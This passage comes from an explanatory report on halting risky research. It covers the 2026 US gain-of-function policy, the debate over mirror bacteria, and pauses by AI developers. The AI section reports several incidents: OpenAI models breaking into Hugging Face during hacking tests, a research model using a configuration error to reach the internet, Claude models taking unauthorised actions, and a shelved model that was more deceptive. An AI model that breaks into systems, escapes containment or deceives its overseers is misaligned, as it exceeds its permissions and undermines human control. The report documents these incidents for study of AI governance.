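The policy makes no exception for laboratories with better containment. Under the recombinant DNA rules of 1976, scientists could do many riskier experiments if they used stronger containment. The 2026 review instead calls for changes that keep an experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research at all. The policy therefore sets no condition under which dangerous gain-of-function research can restart, although the government must revisit the policy at least every four years. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya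 defended this approach by arguing that there are "categories of research too risky to pursue", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

For projects suspended in 2025, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promises to lift the suspension as soon as agencies have issued guidance and set up the new review body. The guidance was due within 120 days, in November 2026, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days. The review body was due within 90 days, in October. Once both are in place, agencies will sort the projects under the new definition. As in 2017, work can resume after officials set up new oversight, even if they have learned nothing new about the danger.

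### Who checks, and what happens to those who break the rules

The scientist who proposes an experiment must first judge, in writing, whether it meets the definition. A local committee of at least five experts with no stake in the project then helps assess any work that might meet it. An official at the university or company certifies the application. A project that the agency wants to fund goes to a single review body for the whole government, which should answer within 90 days. Agencies can ask for a faster review in a public health or agricultural emergency, or for work critical to national security.

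The review body may also audit up to a quarter of each year's declarations by scientists that their work is not dangerous. This addresses the old complaint that risky proposals never reached a reviewer. The title "independent third-party review body" overstates its independence, because the funding agencies set it up and it only makes recommendations to them. Under the 2013 rules, by contrast, a refusal by the department's reviewers prevented funding.

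The policy also contains a stopping rule, which the halts of 1974, 2012 and 2014 all lacked. If an experiment under way appears to meet the definition, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report such a result, both the scientist and the institution can lose their federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

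That penalty gives scientists a strong reason to pay attention, but it may also make them avoid any experiment whose result they can't predict. Ritterson and Casagrande had warned that institutions already hesitated to share information about accidents because they feared how others would use it. Blame-free reporting would have addressed that fear, but the new policy relies on punishment.

Reactions were mixed, even among supporters of tighter control. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch's view that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would "impede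 our ability as a nation" to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead.

Segal's proposal would help with accidents, but it would not keep published results from someone who wanted to misuse them. The research's value in warning of outbreaks is harder to judge. Kawaoka argued that the work would improve surveillance and vaccines, but neither side has measured that benefit any better than the risk. A ban would do the most harm if no other method could provide the same warning.

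### Work that the government does not pay for

All the US restrictions since 2013 have relied on control over federal funding. Epstein notes that extending them to private research would take new regulations or a new law. The 2026 policy goes further than its predecessors by requiring institutions that receive federal life sciences funding to report dangerous work paid for by others. It only "strongly encourages" institutions without such funding to follow similar rules, and warns that refusing may hurt their chances of getting federal funding later. According to its first footnote, stopping all such research by US organisations would need further legislation.

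The ban also does not cover most computer-based research. Scientists may use software to design new biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign country or organisation of concern, but the policy applies once they propose to make such an agent. A group of officials will monitor how advances in AI affect the boundary between designing agents and making them.

The policy can only encourage foreign laboratories that have their own funding to stop. The 2012 moratorium covered its signatories' work in every country, whoever funded it, because they had agreed to it themselves. It lasted only until they decided that enough countries were ready for the research to resume.

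## Can biologists stop short of mirror bacteria before anyone can make them?

Biologists are trying to stop work toward mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone could make them, whereas the influenza researchers of 2012 stopped after they had made the viruses that alarmed people. Many of the people best placed to build a mirror bacterium now oppose doing so, and the US government refuses to fund the work. Scientists still disagree about which steps toward one to give up, and no binding international ban exists.

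### Why a reversed bacterium might be dangerous

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but rotating one never makes it match the other. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Life on Earth almost always uses just one form of each molecule. Its DNA has right-handed building blocks, and its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids.

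Handedness matters because molecules in living things work by fitting together. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, gives the example of mirror-image glucose, which tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories because the body's enzymes cannot break it down.

A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Its parts would still fit one another, so in theory it would live and divide normally. Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all the molecules at once, so someone would have to build a mirror bacterium.

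The danger of a mirror bacterium is that its molecules would often not fit those of other living things. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system usually clears them, but it recognises them largely by molecules of one handedness. If it failed to notice a mirror bacterium, the bacterium might multiply until it killed its host, even without the abilities that most germs need to cause disease. Other animals and plants seem to rely on similar recognition, so one kind of mirror bacterium might infect many species.

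Outside the body, the viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that most antibiotics fit targets of only one handedness, so only a few might work against mirror bacteria. Companies could develop new drugs for people, but nobody could treat every crop and wild animal.

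### Which steps have evidence behind them

Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, so the argument combines experiments on mirror molecules with knowledge of ordinary bacteria. Some steps have much better support than others. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that the evidence about immunity is less certain.

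| Step in the argument | Evidence | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Immune systems would respond weakly | In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting-up that helps immune cells recognise them, and do not reliably trigger antibodies | That a whole bacterium would be as hard to notice as a single protein |
| Antibiotics would mostly fail | Computer simulations and the known shapes of the drugs | That real bacteria would behave as the simulations predict |
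| The bacterium could find food | Many ordinary bacteria grow well on nutrients that have no handedness | That it would find enough in a body or in the wild |
| It would have few natural enemies | Knowledge of how viruses and predators attack ordinary bacteria | That this advantage would outweigh its difficulty with other foods |
| It would spread widely and kill many species | Comparison with invasive species | Nearly all of it |

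The main objection to the first step is that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins do on their own. Zhu bases this objection on glycans, the sugar chains that immune systems use to tell their own cells from others. Glycans vary more in handedness than proteins or DNA do, and immune systems can recognise both forms.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had a similar doubt at first, since the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. But the cells that first detect and seize an invader also use handed receptors, and he came to fear that the immune response would fail before the body made antibodies. He co-wrote *Confronting risks of mirror life* with 37 others. Neither argument settles what would happen, because nobody has measured how much the glycans would compensate for everything else.

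The last step is the weakest. Adamala and colleagues say only that they "cannot rule out" mirror bacteria invading many ecosystems and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They add that a mirror bacterium with far fewer hosts could still do irreversible harm, so their case does not depend on the worst outcome. Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, is much less worried. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he ranks the risk at "about position 382" on a list of ways that humanity might come to harm, though he also wants more research.

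### How the people who might have built it changed their minds

Chemists pointed out in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Biologists did not act on the warning, because making even a single mirror protein was then hard. By 2019 making mirror cells had become a respectable goal. That year the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Public agencies in China and Europe also supported mirror biology.

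Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological risks, including mirror bacteria. The more Esvelt read about immunity and how microbes compete, the more he worried. In February 2022 he described the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, hoping one of them would. He told Ornes that none did.

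A larger group then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The group included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared in the 2019 grant. John Glass, who had worked towards synthetic cells for about 20 years, joined the worried scientists in early 2024. He recalled that the longer they discussed the arguments, "the more I started feeling ill". Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments.

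The warning about mirror bacteria appeared in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Most of the 38 authors said they had been sceptical of the danger at first, and some had long-term goals of creating mirror bacteria themselves. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

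The recombinant DNA scientists had also stopped work that they wanted to do. Specialists in infection joined their discussion late and found the fears exaggerated. With mirror bacteria, the specialists joined before the warning appeared, and the ones Relman asked made the fears worse. This removes one common reason for false alarms, that the people raising them don't know the relevant field, though it doesn't prove the danger is real.

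Adamala and colleagues also rejected weakened laboratory strains as a safeguard, though such strains had helped end the 1974 moratorium. Mirror bacteria might escape such safeguards by evolving or through human error. Even if they did not, someone else could later make a version without the safeguards. Adamala and colleagues therefore oppose making any mirror bacteria, including ones designed to be safe.

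### Much advice, but no ban

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement at Asilomar saying that mirror life should not be created unless future research "convincingly demonstrates" that the risks are not severe. Two of the 38 authors reported in Think Global Health that, as far as their group knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. They called on governments to turn this restraint into lasting policy.

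The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted the first international conference on the subject that June. Biologists discussed it again in Manchester in September, and then at a two-day workshop in Washington. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' proceedings of the workshop, records individual views instead of a consensus. Participants asked how quickly an immune system would respond to mirror molecules, whether mirror organisms could survive in nature and what might eat them. One said that significant evidence needed to judge the threat was lacking, and another thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce it.

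UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to Ireland. Several funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have also said they will not pay for research that leads to a mirror microorganism. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its list of subjects with a risk of misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had announced a moratorium.

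The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* followed on 9 March 2026. It describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It recommends that many countries act together, for example through a dedicated global forum that would set red lines well before anyone could build mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose chairs come from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China, is preparing recommendations on where to draw those lines.

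The sources of this apparently broad consensus are not independent of one another. WHO draws heavily on the 2024 article and its technical report. Some of the article's authors advise a new charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked for the Washington workshop and provides staff for the Carnegie group. The charity's backers include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had funded Esvelt's early work.

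GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a meeting in Geneva where participants asked "who funds the alarm" as well as who funds the science. The funding does not make the analysis wrong, and many of the authors were arguing against their own former ambitions. But several institutions repeating one analysis provide less assurance than several teams reaching the same answer separately. If the 2024 report overestimates how well mirror bacteria would evade immune systems, the advice based on it contains the same error.

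### What the US policy says

The United States Government policy of July 2026 names mirror organisms only in a footnote, which appears twice. The footnote is attached to the first banned outcome, "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent", and reads, "This includes creation of mirror organisms."

The ban covers research that merely seeks such an outcome, so a proposal to build a mirror bacterium would be ineligible for federal money now, even if success were 20 years away.

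The policy does not mention mirror ribosomes, mirror genomes or any other step toward a mirror organism. A laboratory that wanted a mirror ribosome to make drugs, not to create a mirror organism, would need a special review only if experts saw more than a remote chance that the project would lead to one. Even then, the laboratory could argue that the rules did not apply, because they cover research with a "biological agent", which the policy defines as something capable of causing harm. Agencies could settle this in their guidance. As written, the policy is clearest about mirror organisms themselves, and it does not bind a company that takes no federal money.

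### Where should the line go?

Hardly anyone in the debate defends building mirror bacteria. Fady calls a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life "completely uncontroversial as a starting point".

Adamala and colleagues would draw the line somewhat earlier. They recommended preventing anyone from making a full mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They also suggested considering whether to monitor purchases of some mirror building blocks. But they wanted no new restrictions on making individual mirror proteins or pieces of mirror DNA for other purposes, since these molecules cannot reproduce.

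The hardest case is the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Chemists currently build mirror proteins laboriously. A mirror ribosome could make them much more efficiently, which would help drug developers but also bring a mirror cell closer. Adamala sees the ribosome as a natural place to stop. Ellington, despite his doubts about the danger, told the Washington workshop that it might be a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it for manufacturing outside cells if nobody ever put it into a living organism or synthetic cell.

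Zhu opposes stopping there. He agrees that it should be uncontroversial to prohibit anything, mirror or natural, that could endanger health or the environment, but he objects to restricting molecular research because of an organism that is "well beyond the reach of present-day science". Zhu's group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest yet reported. It has been working on a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from finishing. Biologists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts.

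Dozens of mirror molecules, on the other hand, are already in development as drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases. The body breaks them down slowly, so a dose lasts longer, and they provoke a milder immune response. Mirror enzymes might also break down plastic, and mirror DNA might store data for long periods.

Zhu compares early restrictions to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, or banning gene cloning long before anyone used it to make insulin. The gene cloning comparison is weaker than it looks, because biologists halted two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment in 1974 and still got bacteria to make insulin a few years later. A narrow halt need not prevent much useful work, although stopping before the mirror ribosome would end a project that Zhu's own laboratory has pursued for a decade. That gives him a stake in the answer, but he also knows better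 than most people how hard the work is.

Zhu proposes a checkpoint rather than a fixed limit. It would be reached when someone first assembles an ordinary-handed, self-replicating cell from parts taken from living things. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to write rules, and they would know more by then. The proposal outlines a real stopping rule, because scientists could tell when someone had reached the checkpoint. It also responds to a complaint from Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, who told Ireland that people who think it is too early to act should say what signs they are waiting for.

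The checkpoint works only if it leaves enough time to act, and scientists disagree about whether it would. Adamala thinks the path from a mirror ribosome to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, she said the plan for a mirror cell did not depend on "scientific breakthroughs that might never happen". Participants in Washington listed the difficulty of the steps after a ribosome as an open question.

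Governments can also be slow. The United States missed its own deadline for a single policy on pathogens, and an agreement among many countries would probably take longer. It would be safer if governments drafted the rules now and brought them into force when somebody reached the checkpoint.

The best argument for stopping at the mirror ribosome is that it may be the last step that is both easy to recognise and still far from a living cell. However, a mirror ribosome has substantial benefits, unlike a mirror organism, and this is the best argument against stopping there. Fady's compromise would keep most of those benefits, but it depends on everyone who later has the technology keeping the same promise.

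### Why the halt has been easy so far

The scientists who renounced mirror bacteria gave up a distant goal, whereas the influenza researchers had to stop experiments that were already working. Renouncing mirror bacteria also meant giving up little of practical value. The main use anyone has suggested for them is to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. Recombinant DNA, by contrast, created an industry because it could do things that no other method could.

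There is also time, although nobody knows how much. The 2024 paper suggested that mirror life might be possible in 10 to 30 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives the same range nearly two years later, which suggests that it is a rough judgement. Building the organism would first require several expensive steps, and some of these, such as making a mirror ribosome, would be hard to mistake for anything else, though a secret project could still hide them.

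The halt has held so far, but that is weak evidence that it will last, because it has been easy to keep. No company has stood to profit from breaking it, and no government has had reason to fear that a rival was ahead. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company that promises its mirror life is "completely safe" and asks the public to trust its containment. Permitted research may make breaking the halt more tempting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that further progress on mirror components could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more people could attempt it.

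The agreement's condition for restarting work would also be hard to meet. Researchers can test some of the fears without making a mirror organism, and Fady's centre has listed low-risk experiments and is supporting them with grants. He thinks the most important question is whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria. If immune systems responded strongly to a range of mirror molecules, the case for alarm would be weaker. But that would not show that a body could clear a living infection, or that the bacteria would die out in soil and water. Nobody has said how much evidence would count as "compelling", or who would decide.

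Adamala and colleagues also wanted research on detecting mirror bacteria, in case somebody makes them anyway. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now have a way to detect them. Detection could give earlier warning, but Adamala and colleagues say no countermeasure is likely to stop mirror bacteria once they have spread through the wild.

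## When have AI developers paused or held back, and on what grounds?

Biologists could give up mirror bacteria at little financial cost because no company was selling them. AI developers sell their systems and compete to improve them, so stopping costs them money and lets competitors gain on them. None of the leading developers stopped when outsiders asked them to in 2023 and 2025. In 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, halted some training and some releases, mostly for a few weeks at a time. They usually did so after a system had done something it should not have or a test had turned out badly.

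### Calls to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

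No leading laboratory paused in response to the 2023 open letter, and no government required one to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he thought the letter lacked technical detail about what needed to stop. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The proposed limit on how powerful new models could be would also have been hard to enforce, because nobody can be sure how powerful a model is until they have trained it. The signatories wanted such systems built only once there was confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, but they did not say who had to be confident.

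In October 2025 the same institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called on governments to prohibit the development of AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The conditions for restarting were clearer than those in 2023, but the statement still didn't specify how to measure whether they had been met, and the leading developers continued their work.

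On 28 July 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development as it becomes automated. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, but Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to do so if it ever became necessary.

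They gave two reasons. The first is that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results. The second is that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of that day's list, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,386. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed and warned in a comment that the plan would work only internationally and could make things worse if done badly. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing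 the mechanisms before the government got involved.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within about a day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

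That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had objected to the idea two days earlier.

None of this was a promise to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks it can be safe. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a stopping rule of a sort, but it depends on the beliefs of the company's leaders, which outsiders cannot observe.

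### What the companies stopped

In the main cases where AI developers chose to halt, the cause was a failure that had already happened, a bad test result, or a hazard that had not yet appeared.

| When | What stopped | How long | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI: release of its full GPT-2 model | Nine months | Hazard not yet seen |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic: riskier training exercises and some hacking tests | Several weeks for most | Failure |
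| August 2026 | OpenAI: one stage of training for its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Failure and test result |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: work on its Astra model with weaker security | Until the work met a new standard | Test result |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | Failure |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Test result |
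| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Test result |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Hazard not yet seen |
| Announced November 2026 | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Hazard not yet seen |

Only three of the nine cases came before a failure or a bad test result. One was in 2019, and Amodei announced the other two in the same essay.

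Parekh writes that the US government also forced a halt in June 2026, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, then restricted OpenAI's.

### After something went wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the largest planned run was still on hold on 19 August, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

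OpenAI required a set of safeguards before work could restart. The Chinese news service 财联社, in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”* (2026), reports that work on Astra or anything more advanced had to move to the company's strictest protections before it could continue. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It estimated that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers, so the safeguards will keep costing money long after the pause.

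OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some internet users asked what evidence outsiders could see, and whether other laboratories might start citing safety to explain training runs that were going badly. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a laboratory has paused for safety or because a run is going badly. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so it had not yet affected customers in a way they could notice.

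A second incident followed within weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The incident shows that the August changes had left a gap. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by then OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access during the training of frontier models. An inspector could check the ban on internet access as a condition for restarting.

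In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models took unauthorised actions during hacking tests. In August, it argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, but then revealed that it had halted some work after the incidents. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own hacking tests. It also suspended the riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks.

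Anthropic paused training to install live monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which the models work. Most training had resumed by 1 September, but some high-risk exercises stayed paused until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to product work.

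### After a bad test result

OpenAI's August halts had another cause besides the break-in. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's if-then commitments. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

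On 7 August OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls and put off the model's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Of all the halts so far, this one comes closest to how if-then commitments are meant to work. OpenAI had described the trigger beforehand, and it acted when tests suggested a model might have met the trigger, without waiting for proof. But the framework had not prevented the break-in a few weeks earlier.

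OpenAI shelved another model because of how it behaved. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI continued the line of work and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

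By November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough. It kept selling the models it had already released. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Requiring better classifiers before resuming releases is a sensible way to address misuse by customers, but Amodei did not say how much better they must be.

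### Before anything had gone wrong

In 2019 OpenAI held back a model because it feared misuse that nobody had yet seen. That February it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a much smaller version out of concern that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay limited the public's use of the model but did not restrict OpenAI's research.

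The closest thing to a precautionary halt in training is Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the decision, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

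Some coverage confused the six-week pause on pretraining with the pause on general release. Johnson describes the six weeks as extra time before a finished model comes out, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) leads with the release pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei applies the six weeks only to a model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain.

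Amodei said Anthropic could wait longer to start pretraining its next frontier model "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but he did not say what progress would be satisfactory. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff have moved to safety work from the teams that make the models more capable. These moves are better evidence of intent than the date, because those people cannot also be building the next model.

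One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. Outside evaluators may be better placed to check whether it is, since Johnson reports that staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees.

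Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. During the wait, other staff can use the new model and researchers can use the old ones. The delay is a precaution against recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei says AI cannot yet do this fully but may be able to soon.

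These two steps came before any harm, but the hazards were familiar. Companies have long worried about stolen weights and self-improving AI, and models had misbehaved all summer. No developer has stopped work because of an unidentified hazard.

On 5 December 2026 the two companies held back research findings instead of a model. They announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, though they see no immediate threat to the public. Withholding these details gives people who run vulnerable systems time to replace them. But it does not halt the research, and if two companies could find such weaknesses separately, others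 may find them too.

### How much time do the halts buy?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. This is mainly because Anthropic can keep improving its methods during the six weeks and then use them in the January run, which recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates this postponement.

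Amodei, writing a day earlier, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was considering the effect on Anthropic's competitive position, while Lifland was considering the effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Both can be right, because a company can fall behind its rivals without much delaying dangerous AI, especially if the rivals keep going.

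*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had raised $81 billion in what *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) calls the largest stock market debut on record. One day of trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer halt.

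The 14-day wait could matter more, even though it sounds smaller, because it would apply to each new model. Amodei also proposed a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on superintelligence (ASI), and Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
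|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the similar results do not confirm each other. Lifland calls his figures for the longer wait highly uncertain. They also assume, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, and it does not bind other companies.

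Gould and Bostock explain that the waits gain so little because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also finds the promise inadequate, and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

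The waits are also shorter than Amodei's aim. In September he had written that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. His proposal partly addresses this, since a government agency could extend the 60 to 90 days substantially.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about what should replace voluntary halts. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he prefers blocking the training or release of models that pass set capability levels without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland prefers limiting computing power, and he also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

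This stems from a disagreement about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress. By Amodei's account, US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so taking even an extra year or two would use up the US lead unless China slowed down as well.

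## How far do the physics and biology cases carry over to advanced AI?

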